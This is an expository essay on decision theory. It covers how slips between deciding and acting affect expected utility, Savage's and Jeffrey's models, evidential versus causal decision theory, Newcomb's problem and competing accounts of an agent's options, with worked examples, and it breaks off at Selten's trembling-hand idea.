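# Deciding and choosing when outside forces help fix what an agent does

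## How the environment can come between a decision and its outcome

An agent can decide on one act and, because of a gust of wind, a failed muscle or a damaged brain, do another. Decision theory studies how an agent with certain beliefs and preferences ought to choose when it does not know everything that bears on the result. In most textbook cases, the uncertainty begins only after the act. A gambler, for example, is certain to place the bet he chooses but does not know where the roulette wheel will stop.

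Suppose a walker on her way to a hut reaches a fork. She can take a ledge above the sea or an inland path that is longer and duller but sheltered. She values arriving by the ledge at 10 and arriving by the path at 8. But a gust may blow her off the ledge, and she values a fall at -90.

### From deliberation to outcome

The walker first deliberates, weighing what she believes against what she wants. Deliberation ends in a decision, an inner event that normally starts a movement. Her act is whatever her body then does, whether or not she decided on it, so even a fall counts here as an act. The outcome is everything she cares about that results from the act and the state of the world.

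Wolfgang Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, also assumes that beliefs and desires cause a decision, which then causes the act. He uses this to define what an agent can do. A decision is available to her if she would make it given suitably different beliefs and desires, and she can do whatever some available decision would bring about. A hiker at a junction can therefore turn left or right, because her direction depends on what she thinks, whereas someone who has fallen out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she thinks.

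Outside forces can come between a decision and its outcome at three points, the last of which is after the agent has acted. An archer shoots exactly as she meant to, but the deer steps aside. A walker crosses a ledge to reach a hut and finds it locked. Both did what they decided to do, and only the state of the world kept them from getting the outcome they wanted.

A force can also intervene between decision and movement. The walker decides to cross and the wind takes her off her feet, or a patient decides to raise his arm and the muscles do not respond. These are slips, in which the act differs from the decision because of something outside the deliberation. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, points out that some time always passes between deciding and acting, if only seconds, so an agent can never be quite certain that she will be able to do what she decided. Schwarz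 describes a robot that can slip in the same way. Its decision module sends the command to move left, but the floor may be slippery or a glass wall may stand in the way. If the robot gives such interference a probability of 0.2, it can expect to move left with a probability of only 0.8.

Finally, something can go wrong in the deliberation itself. Suppose a brain injury has dulled the walker's fear of heights, and she decides on the ledge where before the injury she would have decided on the path. If she then crosses the ledge, there is no slip, since her body does what she decided and the outside cause acted earlier, on her deliberation. This case differs from the previous kind in the stage at which the cause acts, not in whether it acts inside her body. A stroke that cuts the pathway from the decision to her legs also happens inside her head, but it leaves her deliberation intact and produces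 a slip.

The gust on the ledge is harder to classify. If she decided only to take a first step onto the rock, then she did what she decided and the wind spoiled the result. If she decided to make the whole crossing, her body did something else, and the gust caused a slip. The second reading is more natural because she had the crossing in mind.

### What the ledge is worth

To compare the two routes the walker needs numbers for how likely a gust is and for how much she minds falling. The likelihood comes in as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, takes probability in this personal way, as the confidence a particular individual has in a particular proposition, and he allows that two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ. The other ingredient is utility, which measures how much the agent wants each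 outcome. Her possible results are these:

| | Gust | No gust |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the ledge | -90 | 10 |
| Decide on the path | 8 | 8 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities in its row, with each one weighted by the probability of its column. If the walker's credence in a gust is p, deciding on the ledge is worth

(1 - p) × 10 + p × (-90) = 10 - 100p.

Deciding on the path is worth 8 whatever the wind does. The two decisions are equally good at p = 0.02, so she should go inland if she thinks a gust is more than 2% likely. At 5%, the ledge is worth 5, which is 3 points less than the path. The threshold is low because, compared with the path, the ledge gains her only 2 points in calm air and loses her 98 in a gust.

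These sums use her credence, not the true frequency of gusts. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes what an agent ought to do given all the facts from what she ought to do given her beliefs. On a morning when no gust came, the ledge was the better route given the facts, but a walker who put the risk at 5% and went inland still chose well.

### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's

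The table above follows Savage's model of decision problems. In his model, a state of the world is a description of everything relevant, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl is the function that gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. An act in Savage's sense is therefore an option, or a row of the table, rather than a bodily movement.

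If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet, Savage adds states, so that there are four, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to the culinary question. Slips can be handled the same way. If the walker is unsure whether a gust would throw her, she can split the gust column into gusts she withstands and gusts she does not. If she is worried about her legs, she can add a state in which they fail. Similarly, Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* notes that one can model a machine with chancy effects as a deterministic system in which an action's effect depends on some unobserved feature. The chance can also be kept out of the states. As Pollock notes, Anscombe and Aumann in 1963 let the functions assign each state probabilities of outcomes instead of a single consequence.

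Savage's model can give the right number for the ledge only if the row stands for something that the walker can do and still fall. A row headed "crosses the ledge" would have no sensible entry under "gust", because a walker whom the gust throws off has not crossed. Philosophers disagree about whether the row should stand for a decision, an attempt or something more abstract.

Savage's model also leaves out the period of time in which a slip happens. Its acts and decisions are timeless. The person decides once, for all contingencies, and a plan such as "take the ledge, but turn back if the wind rises" counts as just another act. The model assigns probabilities only to states. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, objects that Savage's agent never gives a credence to the proposition "I choose act f". It also objects that she must rank every function from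 states to consequences, including ones she thinks impossible. For example, the walker would have to rank a route on which a gust carries her safely to the hut and calm air throws her into the sea.

In *Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey sets out a framework, which he and the mathematician Ethan Bolker offered in 1965, that again treats the agent as part of the world. A single space of possibilities covers the agent's choices along with everything else, so each point represents a particular choice and a particular state of the rest of nature. Schwarz quotes Jeffrey's reason for this, which is that "the human agent is taken to be part of nature". An option is a proposition, and choosing it means deciding to make it true. Its value is the utility the agent expects conditional on its being true.

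In Jeffrey's model, an agent can be uncertain about her own act, because "the walker crosses the ledge" is a proposition of the same kind as "a gust blows at noon". Both have probabilities, and the probability of the act changes as she deliberates. Once she chooses the act, its probability rises close to 1 but doesn't reach it. Jeffrey writes that an agent who adopts a conditional plan may be wrong about whether the condition holds, "bungle an attempt" to do her part, or change her mind. If a walker thinks there is a 5% chance that a gust will stop her, her credence that she will cross, given that she has decided to, is 0.95. Jeffrey's model treats the remaining 5% as uncertainty about what she will do as well as about the wind, whereas Savage's treats it as uncertainty about the wind only.

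Not everyone accepts credences of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Levi argued in 1991 that probabilities over one's own acts have no sensible interpretation, while Joyce and Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that they are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them. Distinguishing the decision from the act partly eases this disagreement. It may well be odd for the walker to bet on what she will decide while she is still deciding, but she can sensibly doubt that her feet will hold in a wind. A theory of slips needs at least this doubt about whether she will carry out her decision.

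### Evidence and causation

Jeffrey's framework is a way of describing an agent, and *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* stresses that it is compatible with more than one rule for choosing. The two best-known rules differ on what it means to weigh an outcome by its probability "if" the agent takes an option.

A simple decision table, with acts as rows and states as columns, is reliable only when the states do not depend on the acts. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She takes "will pass" and "won't pass" as her states and reasons that she should not study, since she would have more fun that way whether or not she passes. This is a mistake because studying makes passing more likely. If she studies, she has a 90% chance of passing, with utilities of 1 for a pass and -8 for a fail. If she does not, she has a 20%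 chance of passing, with utilities of 5 and -2. The expected utility is therefore 0.1 for studying and -0.6 for not studying.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) gets these weights from what the agent should expect on learning that she takes the option. Causal decision theory (CDT) gets them from what taking the option would bring about. With U for utility, Cr for credence and the sum running over the possible outcomes O of an option A, the formulas are:

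- **EDT:** EU(A) = Σ U(O) × Cr(O / A)
- **CDT:** EU(A) = Σ U(O) × Cr(O // A)

The single stroke stands for ordinary conditional probability, the credence you give O after adding A to what you already believe. The double stroke stands for your credence that O would come about if A were the case. The textbook illustrates the difference by supposing that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who adds this to her beliefs must conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped their use, since she knows that Germany never used any. If she instead asks what would have happened if Germany had had them, she imagines a different end to the war.

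The causal version has several formulations. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) has the agent divide her credence among "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things she cares about might depend on what she does. The formula is U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K), where K runs over these hypotheses. Two hypotheses matter for the walker. On the first, which has probability p, the ledge would lead to a fall and the path to the hut. On the second, both would lead to the hut.

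If the wind has nothing to do with her choice, EDT and CDT agree, and at p = 5% both value the ledge at 5. They differ when her choice is evidence about the wind. Suppose her feel for wind draws her to the ledge on calm days, and she knows this. Her credence in a gust is 5% overall but only 1% given that she decides on the ledge. EDT uses the 1%, values the ledge at 9 and recommends it. CDT uses the 5%, because her decision doesn't affect the wind, and recommends going inland.

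Defenders of EDT answer cases like this with the "tickle defence". If the feel for wind works by giving her an urge toward the ledge, she can notice the urge before she decides. Her decision then gives her no further evidence about the weather, so the two theories agree again. The reply is good when the common cause works through something the agent can feel, but weaker otherwise.

Newcomb's problem is the standard example. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. You face a transparent box containing £1,000 and an opaque blue box. You may take either the blue box alone or both boxes. Last night a very reliable predictor scanned your brain. She put £1,000,000 in the blue box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

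| | £1,000,000 in the blue box | Blue box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the blue box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Suppose you are 95% confident that the prediction is correct and that utility is proportional to money. EDT values taking the blue box alone at 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and taking both at 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so it recommends taking the blue box alone. Under CDT, the contents are already settled and your choice cannot change them, so taking both boxes is worth exactly 1,000 more, however likely you think it is that the million is there.

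People who favour taking one box point out that almost everyone who took only the blue box left with a million, while almost everyone who took both left with a thousand. People who favour taking both answer that the one-boxers did better because they were lucky enough to face a full blue box, not because they chose wisely. They add that a friend who could see into the blue box would advise taking both, whatever she saw there. The two sides have not reached a consensus after more than fifty years.

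Jeffrey came to doubt that this is a proper decision problem. In the story, the choice is strong evidence of the contents, and the contents are strong evidence of the choice. By his formula, these two probabilities together fix the agent's credence about what she will do. If both are 95%, her credence that she will take one box must be exactly one half. It would have to stay there while she deliberates, though deliberation is supposed to end with it near 0 or 1.

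In Newcomb's problem, the chooser does what she decides to do. The walker may decide to cross the ledge and be thrown into the sea by a gust. How should she value the ledge when deciding on it may end in a crossing or a fall, and how does that value change if an outside cause can also affect her decision? There is also the question of who or what, if anything, chose the result. If she falls, it sounds wrong to say that she chose to fall, but almost as wrong to say that the fall had nothing to do with her choice. The debate over moral luck is about how far she should answer for it.

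## What the agent is choosing between when the act may fail

The walker's table had rows for deciding on the ledge and deciding on the path because the more natural rows, crossing the ledge and taking the path, would leave out the risk of a fall. A walker who falls has not crossed, so her credence in a fall, conditional on her crossing, is zero. The -90 then drops out of the sum, and crossing is worth 10 however strong she thinks the wind is. The path is still worth 8, so she would have to take the ledge even in a gale.

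Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast, thigh-deep creek. She is able to ford it and so avoid a detour, but she seriously doubts that she can. It seems wrong to call her irrational if she turns back. Yet if fording the creek is one of her options, it is her best one. EDT multiplies the badness of trying and failing by the probability that she fails given that she fords the creek, which is zero. CDT gives the same result, because if Jane forded the creek, she would not be swept away.

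The mistake also appears where there is no risky act to perform. Schwarz is almost sure that he could raise his arms, but there is a small chance that he has just become paralysed, or even that he is a brain in a vat and has no arms. He would hate either condition. Suppose he gives paralysis a probability of 0.001 and a utility of -1,000, and cares about nothing else. If "I raise my arms" is an option, its expected utility is 0, because his arms can go up only if he isn't paralysed. Keeping them down has an expected utility of at most -1, because he may then be paralysed. So he ought to raise them. But his dislike of paralysis gives him no reason to raise his arms, since raising them does nothing to prevent it. Schwarz concludes that raising his arms is not one of his options.

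In each of these cases, the description of the option includes a fact the agent is unsure of: that the wind won't interfere, that her legs are strong enough, that his muscles work. A description can also leave out too much. "Eating something" describes both trying a wild berry and having a cracker instead, and "closing my eyes" may look attractive to someone who would be rewarded only for closing them unintentionally.

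### How much an option should settle

David Lewis proposed in 1981 that an agent's options are the most detailed propositions that she can make true at will, provided that they form a partition, which means that exactly one of them must be true. Schwarz, in *What are our options? (again)*, tries this definition on Bob, who has a button in front of him. The button is a light switch, but Bob only suspects that it is. There are four possibilities:

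| | Light switch | Not a light switch |
|---|---|---|
| Bob presses | A1 | A2 |
| Bob does not press | A3 | A4 |

Bob can bring about A1, in which he turns on the light by pressing the button, but Lewis's definition rightly excludes A1 from his options. If A1 were an option, there would be equally good reason to count A3 as one, and some further option would have to cover A2 and A4. But in A2 and A4 the button is not a light switch, and Bob cannot bring that about. Unfortunately, the definition also excludes everything else, which leaves Bob with no options. For example, "Bob presses the button", which covers A1 and A2, ought to be an option, but the definition excludes it because it is less detailed than A1, which he can also make true.

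Schwarz had earlier proposed to repair this by requiring that the agent have full control over an option. The agent must be able to make true, and also to make false, any non-trivial claim that the option entails. A1 fails this test because it entails that the button is a light switch. But "Bob presses the button if and only if it is a light switch" passes, and so does its negation. If Bob can win a prize by pressing light switches and nothing else, he may aim to do exactly that and succeed. This proposition is still a poor candidate for an option, since whether Bob succeeds depends on what the button is.

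*Objects of Choice* instead lists conditions that any set of options should meet. The Ability condition is that something is an option only if some available decision would make it true. Without it, a theory could imply that a hiker at a junction should fly, if she would like that best. Cover requires that if the agent can make something true, there is an option whose choice would make it true, so a hiker who can turn left or right needs an option for each. Maximality requires that no option entail another, so someone who can raise her left hand or her right hand does not have "raising a hand" as a third option.

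Another condition, which Schwarz calls Deliberational Certainty, is that something is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it merely by making a decision. The idea comes from how deciding seems to work. If you know you can raise your arm and decide to do it, you don't have to look to find out that it will go up. Standard models in philosophy and artificial intelligence build in this condition, since an agent who chooses an option then updates her probabilities as if she had learned that the option was true.

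Requiring the agent to be certain that she *can* make an option true is not enough. Suppose you have two berries, a blueberry and a poisonous tutsan berry, and don't know which is which. You can be certain that you are able to eat the blueberry, because one of your two available decisions would have that result. But no decision could make you certain that you are eating it, and on a theory that counted "eat the blueberry" among your options, you should go ahead regardless of the risk of poison.

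An example of Jeffrey's from 1968 shows how hard it is to meet these conditions together, though each seems reasonable alone. An experienced marksman aiming at a distant target adjusts his posture and the direction of the rifle to what he knows about the wind and the gun. In effect, he selects one of thousands of settings of the torque in his joints. Cover requires a separate option for each setting. Deliberational Certainty requires each option to be something he could become certain of by deciding. "I shoot at the target" is close to certain once he has decided, but it fits all of the settings. A description of the exact torques would distinguish the settings, but he has no idea what his torques are.

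Schwarz doesn't accept that the marksman chooses only to aim and that some unconscious process does the rest. When the wind picks up and the marksman shifts the barrel, his goals and information explain the shift, which makes it as voluntary as anything else he does. Schwarz takes decision theory to concern which available act best fits an agent's aims and beliefs, whether or not she thinks about it consciously.

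Certainty is a problem even when the agent has only two options. Whatever the walker decides to do, she could have misleading evidence that she is not doing it. Schwarz asks whether it would be rational for an agent to bet her life that she is doing what she decided to do.

### Decisions as options

An obvious response is that the agent is choosing between things inside her, such as decisions or attempts, rather than between acts. The walker can't guarantee that she crosses, but perhaps she can guarantee that she tries to cross, or decides to. Sobel, Weirich, Joyce and Hedden have defended versions of this view. The view restores the missing term to the sum, because the walker can decide to cross the ledge and still fall off it. It also suits decisions about the future. If you decide now to go to Paris in the summer, the immediate result is an intention, not a journey, and sometimes the main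 benefit of deciding is that you can stop worrying about it.

Hedden reaches the view by elimination. He requires that an agent be able to take each of her options, that she believe she is able to, and that anyone with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. To support the last requirement, he gives Jane a twin who has exactly the same beliefs and desires but faces a creek she cannot ford. If options were what an agent can do, Jane ought to ford her creek and her twin ought to go home, though neither could tell which of the two she was. If options were what an agent believes she can do, the twin could be required to do something impossible. If they were what an agent knows she can do, the twins would again have different options, since only Jane's belief that she can ford her creek is true.

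Hedden argues that decisions meet all three requirements because what someone can decide depends only on her mind. He appeals to the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that you can decide to do something if and only if you don't believe that your decision would be ineffective. On Hedden's view, Jane's options at a given moment are all the decisions she can make at that moment, each specified so that it excludes the others.

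The proposal also settles a puzzle about an agent who expects to let herself down later. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, and worst to accept and not write it, which is what the professor believes would happen after accepting. If the options are accepting and declining, the professor ought to decline. If they are accepting and writing, accepting and not writing, and declining, the professor ought to accept and write, but the professor cannot do both. When the options are present decisions, there is only one list, and the professor ought to decide to decline. On Bratman's view, the decision to accept and write is not even on that list, because the professor believes that it would not lead to writing the article.

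Hedden's account yields advice for the walker about the ledge, but it is harder to apply to the marksman. We ordinarily identify a decision by what it is a decision to do. The marksman decides to hit the target, or to shoot at it, and neither description distinguishes the way he holds the rifle from thousands of others. Schwarz considers the suggestion that the marksman unknowingly decides to adopt one exact set of torques in his joints. Suppose someone then offered him a prize for making that decision. If it were one of his options, and he had nothing better to do, he would be irrational not to win. But people can be rational without knowing the torques in their own joints.

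The demand for certainty is no easier to meet for decisions than for physical acts. An agent can be unsure exactly what she decided, or whether she decided at all rather than just toying with the idea. She can doubt in advance that she has the willpower to decide. Whether she has the energy to decide is a fact about her body, and she may be wrong about it.

### Gambles over acts

Jeffrey had an answer to the demand for certainty, though philosophers largely forgot it. In the 1960s he noticed that perception raises a similar problem. When you glance at a cloudy sky, you don't become certain that it is cloudy, and you may not become certain of any other proposition either. So he represented an experience as an assignment of new probabilities, short of 1, to a set of alternatives. He then proposed that an option is likewise an assignment of probabilities to several things the agent might end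 up doing. When the walker chooses the ledge, she chooses a 95% chance of crossing and a 5% chance of falling.

Schwarz thinks there is "something deeply right" about Jeffrey's view of options. Many choices are gambles on what one will do as well as on what will follow. The usual formulas for expected utility would have to change, since they average over outcomes given a proposition and Jeffrey's options aren't propositions. But Schwarz's main objection is that an agent needs a way to work out which gambles are open to her.

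For the robot from the previous section, with its 0.2 chance of interference from a wall or a slippery floor, the option is to move left with probability 0.8 and stay put with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor is probably wet, it may have only a 50-50 gamble. Its programmers could try to write these probabilities into it with a rule for the command:

P(moves left) = Cr(no wall, floor not slippery) + 0.5 × Cr(no wall, slippery floor)

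P(stays put) = Cr(wall) + 0.5 × Cr(no wall, slippery floor)

Suppose the robot's credences are 0.7 that the way is clear and the floor is not slippery, 0.2 that the way is clear but the floor is slippery, and 0.1 that there is a wall. The rule gives 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 for moving left and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for staying put. If someone spills water and the credences change to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the rule gives 0.5 for each.

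Under this rule, the robot can respond to news about the floor, but it can't discover that the rule itself is wrong. If an engineer fits wheels that grip well in the wet, the robot will go on using 0.5. If it keeps getting stuck on the edge of a carpet, which the programmers never thought of, its failures will not change the rule. Schwarz wants a robot that can work out for itself when a command is likely to have the desired effect, and revise its view as it gains experience.

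### Tags for control states

Schwarz's solution is to give the robot something in its probability space, L\*, that stands for the command L and nothing else. The robot can then assign one probability to moving left given L\*, another to moving left given L\* and a wet floor, and so on. Artificial intelligence researchers already use something similar, called a transition model, which gives the probability of each new state of the world given the present state and a command.

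These probabilities can change with experience. Whenever the robot chooses L\*, it becomes certain of L\*, and soon afterwards it observes whether it has moved. Suppose it has new wheels and gives equal credence to two hypotheses, that on wet floors the command works half the time and that it works 90% of the time. Its probability of moving left on a wet floor, given L\*, is then 0.7. It chooses L\* on wet floors four times and moves left every time. The chance of four successes is about 0.06 on the first hypothesis (0.5⁴) and 0.66 on the second (0.9⁴). By Bayes's rule, the robot's credence in the second hypothesis rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, and its probability of moving left the next time, given L\*, rises from 0.7 to about 0.87. It can learn this because it records the command separately from the movement.

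Schwarz proposes to treat human decisions in the same way. When someone chooses, her beliefs and desires produce a control state, which may cause a movement, a shift of attention or a new commitment. Schwarz calls this control state a decision. It need not be conscious, and we don't identify it by a content such as "to cross the ledge". For each control state X that the agent could be in, her probability space contains a primitive element X\*, an "option proposition". X\* is a tag whose only tie to X is that choosing X\* reliably brings X about. It does not mean "I decide to cross" or describe anything in her neurons.

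Every control state has its own tag, so the marksman has thousands of options without needing to know anything about torque. The tags are logically independent of one another and of ordinary propositions. The agent can become certain of a tag without taking any risk. The walker who chooses X\* becomes certain of X\*, but X\* does not rule out a gust or a paralysed leg. If we consider only her credences about ordinary matters, she chooses one of Jeffrey's gambles, with probabilities that come from what she has learned about choosing X\*.

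Schwarz concedes that it may seem odd to say that people choose between meaningless symbols. In practice, he says, nobody has to write them in a decision table, because every table simplifies. A table can list "eat a berry from this bush" as an option if paralysis is very unlikely and exactly how you pick the berry makes little difference. Where failure is a serious possibility, "decide to eat a berry" is safer. The walker's table likewise uses "decide on the ledge" as shorthand for a large family of control states that differ in where she puts her feet. This shorthand is harmless as long as those states all carry roughly the same risk.

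The tags can also fill a gap in Savage's model, in which an option is a function from states to outcomes. Economists who follow Savage infer people's preferences from their choices between such functions. They can't use ordinary acts such as saying yes, because whether a person says yes depends on whether she is offered cake or a saucer of mud. But when a person stands at a fork or opens her mouth to say yes, we still have to work out which function she is choosing. Schwarz suggests that we find it by asking what the agent is certain would result from choosing X\* in each state. For the walker, the function maps calm air to reaching the hut and a gust to ending up in the sea, if she is certain that choosing X\* would have those results.

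*Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, allows fewer options. It starts from how people come to have something to choose between, and defines options as mental representations of courses of behaviour that agents "take to be feasible for themselves". Someone picking a restaurant chooses among the few she has thought of, and a painter may choose a picture that nobody has imagined before. The set of options is finite because a mind can produce only so many representations. This account can explain why a person overlooks a route or wrongly dismisses it as beyond her. But it drops the Ability condition, since people take things to be feasible that are not. It also implies that the marksman's fine adjustments are choices only if he represents them. The account need not compete with Schwarz's if it is read as a description of what people consider, because his concerns everything that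 their beliefs and desires control.

### If the decision itself may fail

Schwarz still assumes in his model that the agent can make any decision that she has a tag for. If a demon would strike her down before she could decide to turn left, he is inclined to say that she does not face a genuine decision problem. Hedden treats such cases similarly. In *Options Must Be External*, Koon (2020) argues against Hedden that outside forces can interfere with decisions as much as with anything else, so options can't depend on the agent's mind alone.

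Koon's argument starts from two of Hedden's requirements, that an agent must be able to take her options and that agents with the same mind have the same options. Making a decision takes time, if only a little. For any agent at any moment, there could be a duplicate with exactly the same mind who is about to be killed by a bus. The duplicate will die before she can decide anything, so she has no options. Since the agent has the same mind, she has no options either. Together, the two requirements imply that nobody ever has any options. Koon keeps the requirement about ability and gives up the one about matching minds.

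He doesn't think it helps to excuse blocked agents from the demands of rationality. Suppose a man can invest his savings wisely, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, a guardian angel would stop him from deciding to jump but would otherwise leave him alone. If he buys the tickets, he has still chosen badly, because the angel removes only the option of jumping and his choice between the other two is still open to criticism.

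Once options depend on the world anyway, Koon sees no reason to confine them to the mind. He proposes that an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements the agent can consciously control, specifying what she does with each muscle and each mental faculty over a short interval. This gives her a vast number of options, but he thinks any detailed account will do the same. For example, someone who sets off for Damascus left foot first is doing something different from someone who starts with the right.

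Koon's argument is effective against the claim that an agent's mind settles what she is able to decide. It is weaker against Schwarz, who can say that the woman in front of the bus has the same tags as anyone else with her mind and lacks only the power to act on them. Koon's own options also bring back the problem that opened this section. A complete description of how Schwarz's arm muscles contract entails that they work, so it rules out paralysis just as "raising my arms" does. Koon mentions a related difficulty in a footnote. A woman believes, but is not certain, that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon, and in fact she can. It seems reasonable for her to stay off it, but a theory that lists walking the rope as her best option implies that she is at fault for doing so. Koon notes that Pollock had grappled with this problem.

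*Options for Decision Theory* (Mullen 2018) shows that the same difficulty arises one stage earlier if we treat an agent's options as decisions rather than acts. Brenda comes to a creek and can ford it or go home. She suspects that a being called Black may strike her dead just as she is about to decide to ford it. She values continuing the hike at 10, going home at 0 and being struck down at -50. If her option is "decide to ford the creek", its value is 10, because she can't have made the decision if Black struck first. So according to the theory, she should decide to ford the creek, even though she thinks it half likely that she can't. The calculation leaves out her doubts, just as it left out the walker's fear of falling.

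Mullen credits Pollock with a similar puzzle, which is a direct criticism of the view that options are decisions and doesn't require a supernatural being. Brenda might have a phobia of water that makes her unable to decide to get in. Even a small doubt can cause the error, because the calculation ignores the bad outcome whatever its probability.

Retreating further, say to an act of willing that precedes the decision, doesn't help, because Black could strike before that too. Mullen also considers treating Brenda as unsure which decision problem she faces. If Black is there, she can only go home, and if he is not, she can ford the creek or go home. Weighting the value of each option by the chance that she has it gives 0.5 × 10 = 5 for fording and 0 for going home. This accounts for her doubt but leaves the -50 out of the calculation. Another candidate is "Brenda fords the creek or Black strikes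 her down". It gives sensible results unless Black might also strike when she is about to decide to go home. Each option would then include deaths that happen when she is about to choose the other.

Mullen answers that in such cases the option is the counterfactual *if Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would decide to ford it*. This is true if she fords the creek, and also if Black strikes just as she is about to decide to ford it, because she would have decided to if he had not been there. It is false if she goes home. The option's value is therefore an average of 10 (fording) and -50 (death), weighted by how likely each is given the counterfactual. If the two were equally likely, the option would be worth -20 and she should go home. She breaks even when death is one fifth as likely as fording, since (5 × 10 - 50) / 6 = 0.

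The counterfactual also avoids the objection that ruled out willing as the option. It doesn't describe an event on the way to the far bank, so there is no moment just before it when Black could intervene. When an agent is certain that she can make a decision, Mullen keeps the decision itself as the option.

This solution departs somewhat from the ordinary idea of choosing. If Black kills Brenda, the counterfactual is true, but she has not made it true, because she has done nothing. Mullen acknowledges that an option of this kind is no longer like an action. But it can handle a case that Schwarz leaves open. In a footnote, he admits that even a suspicion that one might be struck down before deciding to turn left seems to be a reason against deciding to, and that his formulas can't take it into account. A walker who fears that she will freeze at the foot of the ledge before she can make up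 her mind has this kind of suspicion. If she fears only the wind, the option "decide on the ledge" is enough, because the gust comes after the decision and the fall counts against that option.

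## How the risk of a slip changes what is worth deciding

When the walker can count on making a decision but not on carrying it out, the value of the decision is an average over the acts it may lead to. The simplest case has only two acts. Suppose the fork lies in thick fog, both routes are safe, and she sometimes ends up on the route she decided against. Let a be the probability that deciding on the ledge puts her on the path, and b the probability that deciding on the path puts her on the ledge. With U for the utility of each act:

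deciding on the ledge = (1 - a) × U(ledge) + a × U(path)

deciding on the path = (1 - b) × U(path) + b × U(ledge)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

difference = (1 - a - b) × (U(ledge) - U(path)).

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, and the ledge and the path are still worth 10 and 8, then deciding on the ledge is worth 9.8 and deciding on the path is worth 8.4. The difference between the two decisions is 1.4 points, which is 70% of the 2-point difference between the acts.

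The factor 1 - a - b roughly measures her control. It is the probability that she takes the ledge if she decides on it, 1 - a, minus the probability that she takes it if she decides on the path, b. As long as the factor is positive, the better act is also the better one to decide on, and slips only lower the stakes. Lower stakes can still change what she should do if making one decision loses her more points than making the other. If deciding on the ledge means giving up 1.5 points in advance for a guide, it is worth doing when the stakes are 2 but not when slips lower them to 1.4.

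When a + b = 1, her decision makes no difference, because she has the same chance of taking the ledge either way. When a + b is greater than 1, the ranking reverses. Suppose an engineer has crossed two wires in Schwarz's robot, so that each command produces the opposite movement 90% of the time. The factor is then 1 - 0.9 - 0.9 = -0.8, and the robot should send the command for right when moving left is better.

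The derivation assumes that an act is worth the same whether or not anything disturbs the agent. That assumption fails if slips tend to happen just when the act would have been most valuable. Suppose half of all days are clear, and the ledge is worth 16 on clear days, for the view, and 4 on dull ones, an average of 10. But clear days are windy, and on those days the wind always turns her back onto the path, which is worth 8. So a is 0.5 and b is 0, and the formula puts the ledge ahead by 1 point. Yet deciding on the ledge gives her 8 on clear days and 4 on dull ones, an average of 6, so she should decide on the path. The formula gives the right answer when applied to each kind of day separately. The difference is 0 on clear days, when she has no control, and -4 on dull days, which averages to -2.

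With more than two acts, slips don't change the ranking if they are the same for every decision. Suppose there is always a 10% chance that an act picked at random replaces the one the agent decided on. Each option then loses 10% of its value, and all options gain the same amount from the random act. The order stays the same and all the differences shrink by a tenth. The ranking can change when one decision risks a bad result that the others avoid.

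### Falls, ropes and forecasts

On the real ledge, the wind throws the walker into the sea instead of sending her to the path, and she should go inland if the risk is above 2%. That limit is the 2 points between the ledge and the path, divided by the 100 points between a crossing and a fall. A 2% chance of falling removes the ledge's whole 2-point advantage, whereas a 2% chance of straying to the path in the fog would have reduced it by only 0.04 points. The limit depends on how bad the fall is and how safe the alternative is. It would be only 0.2% if she valued the fall at -990, and nearly 3% if the path had a 1% chance of an equally bad fall.

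This lets us calculate the value of control. At a 5% risk of slipping, the ledge is worth 5 points to her, so she goes inland, which is worth 8. A rope that cuts the risk to 0.5% raises the ledge's value to 9.5. The rope is therefore worth up to 1.5 points to her, because without it she would go inland and get 8. For somebody who had to cross the ledge, it would be worth the full 4.5 points it adds to the ledge's value.

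The value of the rope does not simply rise with the danger. If it always removes nine tenths of the risk, its value is as follows:

| Risk without rope | Best option without rope | Ledge with rope | Value of rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ledge, 9 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| 2% | either, 8 | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| 5% | path, 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | path, 8 | 8 | 0 |

The rope is worth most at the level of risk where she would otherwise be undecided between the ledge and the path. Above a risk of 20%, even a roped crossing is worse than the path, so she has no use for the rope. A poorer rope that cut the risk from 5% to 3% would also be worthless to her, since it would raise the ledge's value only to 7, which is no better than the path.

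She could instead consult a forecast. If it were perfect, she would take the ledge on the 95% of days without a gust and the path on the rest, for an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9. The forecast is worth 1.9 points, more than the rope, even though it does not steady her on the ledge.

### Trembling hands

Slips also matter when an agent's result depends on what somebody else does. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. In 1975, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed discarding equilibria that depend on nobody ever making a mistake.

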